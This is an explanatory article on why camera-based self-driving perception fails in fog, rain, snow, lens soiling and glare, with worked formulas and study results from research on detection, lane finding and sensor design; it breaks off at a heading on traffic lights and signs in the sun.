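# Adverse weather and changed road appearance as causes of failure in camera-based self-driving perception

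## How does a self-driving car perceive the road?

A self-driving car relies on its perception system, the sensors and software that update a description of its surroundings many times a second. The system has to determine where the road runs, who else is using it and where the car is. In many designs cameras supply most of the information, and in some all of it. Snow, fog, low sun, roadworks and floods can hide the road from a camera. They can also make the road look unlike anything in the recorded driving used to train the software, and the car may then misread a street it has driven many times.

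Much of what the system must recognise is the road itself. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) sort the road's elements by function in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*. Lane lines, kerbs and junctions show the layout, other elements mark off the space a car can use, and signs, traffic lights and stop lines give rules. Traffic cones and temporary barriers also count as road elements when they change where cars may go. The system must also recognise vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

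### One camera frame, from light to a plan of the street

Light passes through the windscreen and the camera lens onto a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, up to a maximum. A filter over each cell lets through only red, green or blue, so software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring cells (debayering). Software also corrects the distortion caused by the lens.

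*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) documents this chain for the cameras behind Cityscapes, a collection of street pictures from 50 cities, mostly German. The two-megapixel sensors took 17 frames a second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 80 centimetres between frames. They recorded brightness in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 levels. The team also compressed each picture to the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image, using a logarithmic curve that gives more levels to dark areas than to bright ones. Detail lost at any of these steps does not reach the neural network.

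The network receives each picture as numbers, about six million for two megapixels with three colour values per pixel. Its first layer multiplies small patches of the picture by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. The sum is high where, for instance, a bright stripe meets a dark surface. Each later layer does much the same to the previous layer's output, so values deep in the network respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or a kerb.

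Separate branches then turn these shared values into different outputs. An object detector draws a box around each car or pedestrian and labels it with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, pavement or person. A lane detector returns lines or curves.

Distance is harder to perceive, because a single camera does not measure it. It can be estimated by multiplying the focal length of the camera (in pixels) by the object's true height, then dividing by the object's height in the picture (also in pixels). For example, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high that appears 50 pixels tall is 30 metres away. If haze blurs the car's lower edge and the software measures only 40 pixels, the estimate rises to 37.5 metres. A neural network learns from examples how size, position and texture relate to distance, rather than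 applying this formula explicitly. The pipeline in *Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) combines such depth estimates with object detection. Learned depth estimation has largely replaced the older method of comparing the views of two cameras.

The last step combines the results from all the cameras into a bird's-eye view, a single map of the street seen from above. Lanes, road edges and vehicles share one scale in metres on this map, which suits the planner, the software that chooses a path and a speed. Zhao and colleagues caution that the map's quality depends on the calibration of the cameras and on accurate projection from picture to map. An error in depth therefore puts the car ahead in the wrong place on the map.

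### How the car finds its own position

The planner also needs the car's position, accurate to well within the width of a lane. Satellite navigation alone can be off by several metres. Motion sensors fill the gaps between satellite readings by adding up the car's accelerations and turns, but their small errors accumulate.

One remedy is a high-definition (HD) map, a detailed stored model of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, matches custom HD maps with live sensor data to find a vehicle's precise location, Automotive Dive reports. Suppose the map puts the kerb 2.0 metres to the right of the car's presumed position, but the sensors measure 1.7 metres. The car is then 30 centimetres further to the right than the software had assumed. Making many such comparisons at once lets the software determine the car's position precisely.

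A car without an HD map locates itself relative to whatever it can detect at that moment. Its neural network maps lane lines, road edges and junctions as the car moves, and an ordinary navigation map supplies the route. Some systems also match the current camera image with stored images of known places, a method called visual place recognition. Approaches with and without HD maps are converging somewhat, since developers increasingly want HD maps that vehicles update as they drive. All these approaches depend on detecting fixed features. A map can supply lane lines hidden by snow, but the car must first detect enough kerbs, signs or walls to locate itself on the map.

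### What a network learns from labelled pictures

Training sets the network's weights, and it usually starts with people labeling images. For the Cityscapes dataset, annotators outlined every object and surface in 5,000 images. Each image took more than an hour and a half on average, or at least 7,500 hours for the whole set. Annotators outlined another 20,000 images more roughly, in under seven minutes each.

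The network's weights start out random, so its first predictions are random too. For every pixel, the network produces a probability for each class, and the training program compares these with the human label. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a road pixel, the penalty is 0.11 if the network gives "road" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives "road" a probability of 0.1. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the total penalty, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of pictures. After enough rounds, the network labels most of the training pictures correctly, and it may also do well on similar pictures it has never processed.

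The network learns a statistical association between the label "road" and the appearance of pixels that people have given that label. These pixels usually have certain colours and textures, lie in the lower middle of the picture, and are near things such as kerbs and parked cars. A driver knows that the street is still there under the snow, but the network has only the association between appearance and label. A standard network also always has a best guess, even for a surface that was in none of its training pictures, because its probabilities must add up to one across the classes.

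The conditions missing from the training images therefore matter. Cordts and colleagues recorded in spring, summer and autumn and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they believed required specialised techniques and datasets. Companies now collect far more varied data, but rare conditions still make up a small share of it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* reports tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall. The ratio is less than one in a thousand, though a developer can show a network snowy scenes more often in training than they occur on the road. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use.

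### How researchers score a network

For segmentation the usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, it takes the pixels that the network labelled correctly and divides them by all the pixels that carry the class in the prediction, in the human labels or in both:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correctly labelled pixels, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. If a picture contains 1,000 road pixels and the network labels 900 pixels as road, 800 of them correctly, then TP is 800, FP is 100 and FN is 200. The IoU is 800/(800 + 100 + 200), or 73%. If pavement scores 60% and persons 35%, the mean over the three classes is 56%. Real benchmarks count pixels over the whole test set. Cordts and colleagues themselves pointed out that large objects dominate the score, so missing a distant child barely lowers it.

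Recall and average precision (AP) measure how well a detector finds whole objects. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. AP combines the two by going through the detections from most to least confident. Suppose there are four pedestrians and the detector makes five detections which, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. It has found three of the four pedestrians, so recall is 75%. At each correct detection, the precision of all detections up to that point is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. AP is the sum of these values, with zero for the missed pedestrian, divided by four, which gives 69%. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate AP and in how closely a box must fit an object to count as correct, so figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

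Cityscapes also gave early evidence of how much such scores depend on the sample of pictures, even in good weather. Assigning each pixel position its most common training label, whatever the picture showed, scored about 10% mIoU. A network of that period, trained by the team on 500 images, scored 3.8 percentage points better on late-year pictures than on the whole test set. The team suspected that the soft light of cloudy days caused the difference, and a check against temperature was consistent with this. The score was 4.5 points higher in cold, mostly cloudy conditions and 0.9 points lower in warm, sunny ones. Training for one of these conditions raised the score in that condition but not on the balanced set.

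### Cameras alone, or cameras with other sensors

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses that bounce back from surfaces, and it builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does the same with radio waves, in less detail, and also measures speed. Neither is much help in reading the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign, so every design also uses cameras.

Tesla has gone furthest in relying on cameras. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) uses only cameras, and the company began to drop radar in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation summary from the US road-safety regulator. Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). The company argues,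 again in Waymo (2026), that lidar and radar can keep perception going when a camera's view is poor.

A camera-only system costs less than one with extra sensors, which add parts, wiring, weight and more components that can break. Daniel Rosenband of Waymo conceded at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, that cameras alone give decent results early. But he argued that progress then slows, making the step from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability hard, according to ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026). Waymo's business depends on the multi-sensor design, so his claim needs independent evidence.

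### Who is driving, and under what conditions

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under which companies report crashes, distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving using the numbered levels defined by the engineering body SAE. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system helps with steering, speed or both while the driver stays fully engaged and supervises at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system drives without supervision. At Level 3 it does so within stated limits, and a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs no such person as long as the car stays within its limits, and Level 5 has no limits.

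A car's sensors do not determine its level of automation. FSD (Supervised), the version in customers' cars, is driver assistance, and NHTSA puts the number of equipped vehicles at about 2.4 million. Infobae's *En video* (2026) reports that Tesla has also offered a limited number of robotaxi rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car since January 2026. Camera-only cars still have a short record of driving without human supervision. In October Tesla claimed 3.3 million autonomous miles for the service, compared with more than 271 million for Waymo up to June. Tesla's figure had risen to 10 million by early December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether it included supervised driving.

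A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is specifically designed to work, including place, time of day, environment and road features, according to the SAE definition used in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a system for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. ASAM, a standards organisation, gives the example of a motorway system designed only for dry conditions.

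A rule that a self-driving car may drive only in fair weather is easy to write but much harder for the car to check. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to detect when its operating conditions no longer hold, and then either hand control to a human or reach a safe state by itself through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. When a car relies on its cameras to detect fog, the fog impairs the sensors it is using.

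### Three ways to fail

Information loss occurs when the camera image no longer contains the signal the software needs. In dense fog, the pixels that should show the car ahead can take the same values as the fog around it, and no software could detect the car from that frame. Earlier frames, a map or another kind of sensor may supply the missing information. Otherwise, the car has to slow down or stop. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, uses the term "reduced visibility conditions" only for conditions the vehicle cannot clear by itself. The vehicle can deal with ordinary rain by using its wipers and with darkness by using its headlights.

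Perception can also fail when the camera records the signal but it is unfamiliar to the network. A person looking at the same frame can point to the road, but the network gives it the wrong class. This can happen in good weather too. Rosenband showed a picture in which software mistook a red balloon floating in front of a traffic light for the red light itself. More and better training pictures can help with this kind of failure, but they cannot restore a signal that the camera never recorded.

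Finally, the system may perceive the scene correctly but respond wrongly. Waymo describes software that distinguishes between snow, slush, ice and normal road surface and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking to match. If such a system identified ice but did not slow down, better cameras would not fix the problem.

Crash reports often do not establish the cause. In a group of crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. This suggests a perception failure, but does not show whether glare or dust had hidden the vehicle from the camera or the system had failed to recognise a visible vehicle. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the cars' video, which could help determine what happened in each crash.

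## What do snow, rain and fog do to the camera image?

Bad weather can affect a camera image in the air, on the glass or on the road. Fog, falling rain and falling snow weaken the light from the scene on its way to the camera and mix other light into it. Drops, ice and dirt on the lens or windscreen bend or block the light. Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) report in *I Can See Clearly Now* that software for cleaning up images of fog or falling rain cannot repair images taken through wet glass, because the optics differ too much. Snow and standing water on the road change the scene itself, so even a perfect image of a snow-covered street shows no lane lines.

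### How fog removes contrast

Fog consists of water droplets a few thousandths of a millimetre across. They scatter some of the light travelling from a car ahead to the camera, so less of it arrives. They also scatter daylight from the surroundings into the camera, and this added light is called airlight. The further away the car is, the more droplets lie in between, so the car's own light fades with distance while the airlight grows. The standard model, as Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, explain it, adds the two:

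I(d) = J·exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd))

I(d) is the brightness that reaches the camera from an object at distance d, in metres. J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing behind it shows through. The coefficient β (beta), in units of 1/metre, measures how dense the fog is. The factor exp(−βd) is the share of the object's light that gets through, which is 1 at the camera and approaches 0 far away. *SynFog* (2024), a set of simulated foggy pictures, uses a single β for all visible colours because fog scatters them about equally. Distant colours therefore fade towards the grey or white of the fog.

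Subtracting A from both sides shows what happens to contrast:

I(d) − A = (J − A)·exp(−βd)

The difference between the object and the fog behind it shrinks by the factor exp(−βd), as does the difference between two surfaces at the same distance, such as a lane line and the asphalt beside it. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance V at which 5% of the contrast remains. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = −ln(0.05)/β ≈ 3/β. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, choose a visibility and convert it into β before adding fog to clear pictures.

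If visibility is 100 metres, the extinction coefficient β is 0.03 per metre. Doubling the distance to an object squares the fraction of contrast that remains, so an object 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps exp(−3), or about 5%.

Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a dark car has a level of 40 in clear air and the fog has a level of 200. The difference of 160 levels falls to about 36 when the car is 50 metres away and 8 at 100 metres. At 200 metres it is 0.4, less than one level, which rounding can erase. In practice the information is lost at shorter distances, because random sensor noise hides a difference of a few levels.

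Visibility figures from different sources are not directly comparable if they use different contrast thresholds. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a test of AI models that answer questions about pictures, uses a threshold of 2% instead of 5%. Visibility is then 3.912/β, which gives 130 metres for the fog in the example above. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses the 5% threshold and defines fog as visibility of one kilometre or less, which corresponds to a β of at least about 0.003.

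The model assumes daylight and a constant β, but real fog drifts in banks, so Ding and colleagues fit it to one short stretch of road at a time. They note that it does not apply to rain or snow, which vary too much from place to place and moment to moment. Most researchers also apply the model directly to the values in an image file, although it describes light and cameras usually store brightness on a curve (gamma correction). Ding and colleagues found that ignoring this curve biases the estimate of β.

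### What a detector misses in fog

In real driving, fog comes with different light and different traffic, which makes its own effect hard to isolate. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, avoided this by simulating each scene once in clear air and again in three densities of fog. They trained a vehicle detector on clear images only and then tested it on 7,188 frames at each density:

| Visibility | Recall | Precision |
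|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 62% | 81% |
| 165 m | 56% | 82% |
| 100 m | 44% | 78% |
| 50 m | 25% | 69% |

Precision fell far less than recall, so the typical error in fog is a missed object. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) shows how these misses happen, though for drones rather than cars. As contrast fell, the detector's confidence dropped below the threshold for reporting an object. The boxes it still reported fitted their targets about as well as before. Most of the loss occurred between light and moderate fog, which testing only in clear air and thick fog would not have shown.

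Panwar and colleagues also trained the same type of detector on foggy images. Its recall at 50 metres' visibility was 59%, more than twice that of the detector trained on clear-air images. This suggests that many of the vehicles the first detector missed were still detectable in the image, but it had not learned to recognise them when they were so faint. Fog had almost completely hidden others, especially those between 50 and 100 metres away. Training on foggy images may recover fewer of the missed vehicles on real roads, because sensor noise can hide faint vehicles that remain detectable in a simulation. Panwar and colleagues call for checks on real measurements.

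### Raindrops on the lens

Falling rain reduces contrast and makes pixel brightness flicker as drops pass, but a drop that sticks to the glass can do more damage. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) describes such a drop as an unwanted lens that destroys sharpness locally. The camera focuses on the road, so the drop is out of focus. According to *M2GAN* (2021), which proposes a network for removing rain from images, objects behind the drop look larger and rounder, and their outlines become hard to recognise. A lane line that passes behind a drop can appear bent, blurred or cut off.

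Porav and colleagues measured this effect with two cameras mounted 29 millimetres apart behind a clear plastic chamber. A nozzle sprayed drops of water 1 to 8 millimetres across in front of one lens, while the other stayed dry. The team drove around Oxford and recorded about 50,000 pairs of pictures that were nearly identical except for the drops. On 500 labelled pictures, a network trained on dry images scored an IoU of 59% for road markings through the dry lens and 40% through the wet one. Recall dropped from 92% to 63%, and precision from 63% to 51%. Through the wet lens, the network mainly missed more markings, but it also reported more where there were none.

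The team trained a second network to remove the drops, which brought the IoU back up to 54%. Much of the information had therefore survived in distorted form in or around the drops, although such a network also fills gaps with plausible detail that may be wrong. The segmentation and rain-removal networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the exact scores are outdated, but drops still distort the image in the same way.

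In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) blew a fast curtain of air across the lens of a camera mounted outside a research car. A detector found a pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain and 41.6% in rain with the air curtain. The air can clear water from the lens but not the rain between the car and the pedestrian, so water on the lens probably caused at least a third of the missed detections. The remaining misses could come from drops the air did not remove, rain farther away or differences in light. The test was small, with 100 seconds of recording per condition and one lightweight detector from 2020.

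The wiper clears raindrops from in front of a camera mounted behind the windscreen, but new drops stay on the glass until the next sweep. Cameras on the sides and rear of a car usually have no wiper.

### Spray and wet roads

On a wet motorway, a lorry's tyres throw up a cloud of fine droplets, which affects the image much as a patch of dense fog would. For example, a cloud 10 metres deep with a β of 0.15 per metre leaves objects behind it with 22% of their contrast, the same as 50 metres of the fog in the earlier example. The fog formula is only a rough guide, because spray is uneven and changes from frame to frame. A detector may miss a car inside or beyond the cloud. If the cloud hides only the bottom of a vehicle, the detector may find it but misjudge its distance. It might also mistake a dense plume with a sharp edge for a solid object.

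Reflections from wet asphalt can cause perception errors. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, so the camera receives some from every part of the road. Water fills the gaps between the stones and forms a smooth surface that reflects light like a mirror, especially at the shallow angles at which a camera views the road far ahead. The asphalt looks darker and shows upside-down images of tail lights, shop windows and the sky. A detector may report a reflected light as another vehicle, and segmentation may wrongly exclude a bright reflection from the drivable area.

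Painted lines are also harder to find on a wet road. A reflection of the sky can be as bright as the paint, and low sun adds glare. At night, road markings rely on small glass beads that reflect headlight beams back towards the car, and a film of water over the beads weakens this effect. The software typically fails by losing track of the lane. Porav's experiment cannot show how often this happens, because both cameras recorded the same road, wet or dry. The physics of reflection is well established, but the errors that reflections cause in driving software are harder to quantify than those caused by drops on the lens.

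### Snow on the road

According to MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis*, many modern cars stay in their lane by using cameras to measure their distance from the lane markings, which snow covers. Snow also buries kerbs, and ploughs pile up banks that narrow the road. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026), Mark Schmelzle, an engineer working with self-driving vans in Minnesota, pointed out that a snowbank's edges change, unlike a building's. Human drivers operated the vans throughout a snowstorm on 9 December.

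In snow, software may misjudge the drivable area as well as lose the lane. It may count a flat snowbank as road or treat snow-covered asphalt as verge. Tyre tracks make errors more likely, because they form long dark stripes with clear edges that need not follow the lanes.

For a long time, researchers had little data with which to measure any of this. A survey, *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), lists SnowyLane as the first lane-detection dataset with snow covering the road. Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025), in *SnowyLane*, simulated 80,000 frames of German rural roads, in summer and under three levels of snow. They trained three lane detectors on the summer images and scored the share of lane points placed within five pixels of the correct position:

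| Detector | Summer | Light snow, lines still visible | Road fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 92% | 56% | 4% |
| RESA | 92% | 55% | 4% |
| UFLD | 82% | 63% | 62% |

In the middle column, the lane lines were still visible, but white surroundings and wet asphalt reduced the accuracy of SCNN and RESA by well over a third. This loss therefore came from an unfamiliar scene rather than from missing information. On the fully covered road, the lines were no longer visible, and both detectors lost the lane almost completely.

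Gamerdinger and colleagues attribute UFLD's steady 62% to a memorised road layout rather than robustness. All the simulated roads had two lanes of fixed width, and UFLD learned this layout in summer conditions and kept predicting it. On a stricter three-dimensional measure with a tolerance of 10 centimetres, it scored only 14% on the covered road. On a real road with an extra lane, or one narrowed by snowbanks, relying on a memorised layout could make a car steer wrongly with no obvious sign of failure.

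An image may still show where the road goes when snow hides the lane markings. After training on winter images, SCNN scored 75% on fully snow-covered roads. It must have relied on other cues, perhaps the shape of the snow along the roadside, or on the fixed layout. A driver on such a road would look for the white posts that stand about every 30 metres along German rural roads. Two ordinary camera-based object detectors, trained to find these posts in summer, located none of them in snow well enough to place the lane, because they had learned to pick out white posts against green vegetation and the winter background was also white.

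### Snow in the air

A snowflake close to the camera can hide a large object farther away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a flake 5 millimetres across and 20 centimetres from the camera covers 25 pixels, the same width as a car 72 metres away. Flakes also leave streaks because the car moves during the exposure. At 50 km/h, it moves 14 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so a flake that starts one metre ahead and 30 centimetres to the side leaves a streak nearly 50 pixels long. These figures are illustrative and ignore the flake's own motion. Distant flakes blend into a pale haze that lowers contrast. Nearby flakes hide different pixels in each frame, which helps software that combines several frames.

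Gamerdinger and colleagues added artificial snowfall to their test images and found that it affected the lane detectors far less than snow on the ground did. In light snowfall, SCNN trained on summer images dropped from 56% to 47%, while UFLD stayed at 63%. The team concluded that falling snow had no significant effect overall.

Its own figures for roadside posts suggest the opposite. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on winter images found the posts, and a program calculated the lanes from them. On fully covered roads, the three-dimensional accuracy of these lanes was 73% without snowfall and 9% with it, even though training had included artificial flakes. A separate safety score remained at 90%. Flakes easily hide small, thin objects such as posts, but part of a long lane line usually stays visible between them.

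### Snow on signs and cars, and the problem with white

Snow that sticks to objects changes the shapes a network has learned to recognise. A parked car under 20 centimetres of snow has no visible windows or number plate, and its outline looks like a snowbank's. Snow blown against a speed-limit sign can hide a digit, and an LED traffic light may not give off enough heat to melt the snow from its lenses. The likely errors are a missed car, a missed or misread sign and a missed red light. Few studies have measured this effect on its own. The roadside posts in SnowyLane are a milder case, because they kept their shape and only their contrast with the background changed.

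A smooth white surface also makes distances harder to estimate. Software that uses two cameras finds the same small patch in both pictures and calculates its distance from how far it has shifted. On even snow, neighbouring patches look the same, so many shifts fit equally well. Fresh snow can also hide the cues that networks use to estimate depth from one picture, such as road texture and the line where a tyre meets the ground. The software may then place the road surface at the wrong height or a car at the wrong distance.

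Automatic exposure adds to the problem. A simple camera adjusts its exposure until the average brightness of the picture reaches a set level, say 100. Suppose, again for illustration, that a street reflects 20% of the light on average and a pedestrian's dark coat reflects 4%. The coat then appears at level 20. If snowfall raises the street's average to 60%, the camera still adjusts the picture to an average of 100, and the coat drops to about level 7. That leaves a third as many levels to separate the pedestrian from a dark doorway. A longer exposure would brighten the coat but could push the snow to the maximum level, where ruts and the edges of snowbanks disappear. Car cameras use more elaborate methods, such as combining several exposures, but the same trade-off applies.

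### Snow, salt and dirt on the glass

Snow and ice can build up on a camera lens until they temporarily block it completely, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings. Fog can also condense on the lens and blur the picture. Salty road spray dries to a pale film that scatters light from the sun and headlights across the image.

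*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) simulates a wet lens with a formula much like the one for fog. It mixes the scene with an overlay representing the obstruction, in the proportions 1 − α and α, where α is the opacity of the obstruction. Here α depends on position on the lens, not on the distance to the object as in fog. A smear with an α of 0.9 leaves 10% of the contrast of anything behind it, including a pedestrian five metres away. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, the same pedestrian keeps 86%. Fog therefore mostly hides distant objects, whereas a dirty lens can also hide a close one for as long as it stays behind the smear.

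Software can learn to locate the dirt because it stays at the same pixels while the scene moves. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained segmentation networks to mark the soiled parts of an image, which worked better than classifying the image tile by tile. They also found that WoodScape, the dataset of car-camera images they used, had imprecise dirt labels and leakage between its training and test data, which can make a network score better than it would on new images. They corrected for this with a smaller, cleaner selection of images. Earlier scores on the original WoodScape data may therefore overstate how well software can find dirt on a lens.

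## How does glare hide the road from a camera?

Glare occurs when a light much brighter than the rest of the scene, such as low sun or an oncoming headlight, shines into the camera. The pixels that show the light reach their maximum value. Some of the light scatters in the windscreen and lens and spreads over the rest of the image. Reflections between the lens surfaces can also add bright shapes that are not in the scene. The camera may then shorten its exposure, which darkens everything else.

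### Saturated pixels

The sensor converts the charge in each pixel into a number, which in a 12-bit sensor can be at most 4,095. A pixel that has reached this limit is saturated, and more light does not change its value. Suppose that without this limit, the sky beside the sun would produce a value of 50,000 and a traffic light in front of it 6,000. The sensor records 4,095 for both, so the traffic light can't be distinguished from the sky.

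Processing cannot recover a saturated pixel's original brightness, because the camera records every brightness above its limit as the same number. Software can fill the white patch with plausible detail, or use an earlier frame in which the patch was somewhere else, but the saturated pixels do not show whether a traffic light was there.

How easily this happens depends on the camera's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. Engineers usually give it in decibels (dB):

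Dynamic range = 20·log10(max/min)

A ratio of 10 is 20 dB, and each extra bit adds about 6 dB. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) used pictures from a 12-bit Nikon consumer camera and from a Sony IMX490 sensor that recorded driving scenes in 24 bits. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), a study of simulated cameras, used street scenes with a ratio of about 500:1.

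| Sensor or scene | Ratio | Dynamic range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated street scenes | 500:1 | 54 dB |
| 12-bit sensor | 4,096:1 | 72 dB |
| 24-bit sensor | 16.8 million:1 | 144 dB |
| Scene with the sun in it (illustration) | 100 million:1 | 160 dB |

The sensor figures are upper limits, because random noise hides the darkest levels. The last row assumes the sun is 100 million times as bright as a dark object in the shade. Driving software does not need detail in the sun, so a 24-bit camera can saturate on the sun and still record the road. A 12-bit camera loses much more of the scene, at the bright end or the dark end.

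### How stray light veils the image

Ideally, light from a distant lamp would reach only the pixels that show the lamp. In practice, some of it scatters off dust and scratches or reflects inside the camera and lands elsewhere on the sensor. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this with a glare spread function:

g(r) = p₁·δ(r) + p₂·exp(−p₃·r^p₄)

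Here r is the distance in pixels from the bright point. The first term represents the light that lands where it should, and the second represents the stray light, which fades with distance. The team found p₁ to p₄ by photographing a small lamp through a 2-millimetre hole in cardboard. The function has to cover an area twice as wide and twice as high as the image, because a light in one corner can affect the opposite corner.

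The stray light forms a veil that lowers contrast, an effect known as veiling glare. Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 2,000 units and the asphalt 1,000. The contrast is (2,000 − 1,000)/1,000, or 1. If the veil adds 9,000 units to both, they rise to 11,000 and 10,000, and the contrast falls to 0.1. This can happen without saturating either pixel, since a 16-bit sensor can record values up to 65,535.

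The marking is still 1,000 units brighter than the asphalt, but much of this difference can disappear when the camera compresses the image to 8 bits. With a logarithmic curve, the veil reduces the difference in the 8-bit image from 16 levels to about 2.

Subtracting the veil before compression would restore the contrast but leave the noise the veil added. Light arrives as separate photons, and the random variation in their number grows with the square root of that number. If each unit in the example is one detected photon, the veil raises the variation on the asphalt from about 32 units to 100. A bright marking would still stand out, but a worn one only 50 units brighter than the asphalt would be hard to find in a single frame.

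Like a smear on the lens, and unlike fog, this veil can hide a nearby pedestrian as easily as a distant one.

### Ghosts and flares

Light that bounces between lens surfaces can form separate discs, streaks or spots, called ghosts. They tend to lie on a line from the light source through the centre of the image. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a study of spacecraft cameras, describes simulations that place ghosts along this line. Ghosts and the scattered light around a source are together called lens flare.

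*FlareX* (2025), a dataset for training software to remove flare, includes pictures in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind a flare. In another picture, the detector labeled bicycles as motorcycles. Removing the flare corrected these errors, so the images still contained enough detail to identify the objects. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often flare causes errors.

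A flare's position in the image affects detection, as does its strength. In *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Willems and colleagues (2026) placed flares at different points in the same scene, and the detector's confidence scores changed with the position, even for weak flares. The flare moves across the image whenever the car turns, so a detector may find a cyclist in one frame and miss them in the next.

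Flashing lights can have a similar effect without any movement. *PaniCar* (2025) tested four object detectors on video of emergency vehicles recorded by commercial driver-assistance cameras and found that the flashing lights disturbed detection. Adding a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, did not solve the problem.

The windscreen can also reflect the dashboard into a camera mounted behind it. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that these reflections are hard to identify in a flat image because a single camera does not measure depth.

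### Automatic exposure and tunnels

A simple automatic exposure program darkens the rest of the image when the sun enters the picture or fresh snow brightens a street. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, an exposure short enough to keep the sky from saturating made cars in the shade harder to see. Giving more weight to the centre of the image when setting the exposure reduced this risk. The best exposure time was 0.12 milliseconds in one test and 12 milliseconds in another.

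A longer exposure can also hide road users at night. *ISETHDR* (2024) compared phone pictures of a cyclist and a motorcyclist in front of headlights with simulations of similar scenes. Both riders became brighter as the exposure rose from 5 milliseconds, but by 40 milliseconds the headlight flare had spread over much of them. The simulated flare was about the same size as the real one.

Tunnels combine both problems. Inside, the camera sets its exposure for the dark walls, so the exit becomes a white patch that can hide a stationary car just beyond it. At the entrance, the tunnel is a black patch in a bright image. If the exposure takes half a second to adjust, a car at 80 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. According to the 2021 survey, high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras largely prevent the sudden loss of visibility at both ends.

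### Low sun on wet and snowy roads

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) distinguishes between direct glare, when the sun shines into the camera, and indirect glare, when a wet or shiny surface reflects sunlight into it. Indirect glare can saturate the road's part of the image and make lane markings impossible to detect. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), a test of lane detection, includes this case because white and dashed lines are especially vulnerable when the sun is straight ahead. Snow and ice can also reflect strong light into the camera, and glossy ice can produce a bright reflection much like a wet road's.

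*Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) compared networks that steered a car using a camera, lidar or both. On a real road, the car encountered both kinds of glare when low sun caused lens flare in the camera and overexposed the wet road. The camera-only network performed worst, the combined networks better and the lidar-only network best. The combined networks were trained on too few overexposed images to learn to ignore the camera when it was unreliable.

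The sun moved between test drives, so the networks did not face identical conditions. The road was also narrow with sharp bends, and none of the networks drove it well. They are now old, but the experiment showed how an image damaged by glare could make a system using both a camera and lidar perform worse than one using lidar alone.

### Traffic lights and signs in the sun

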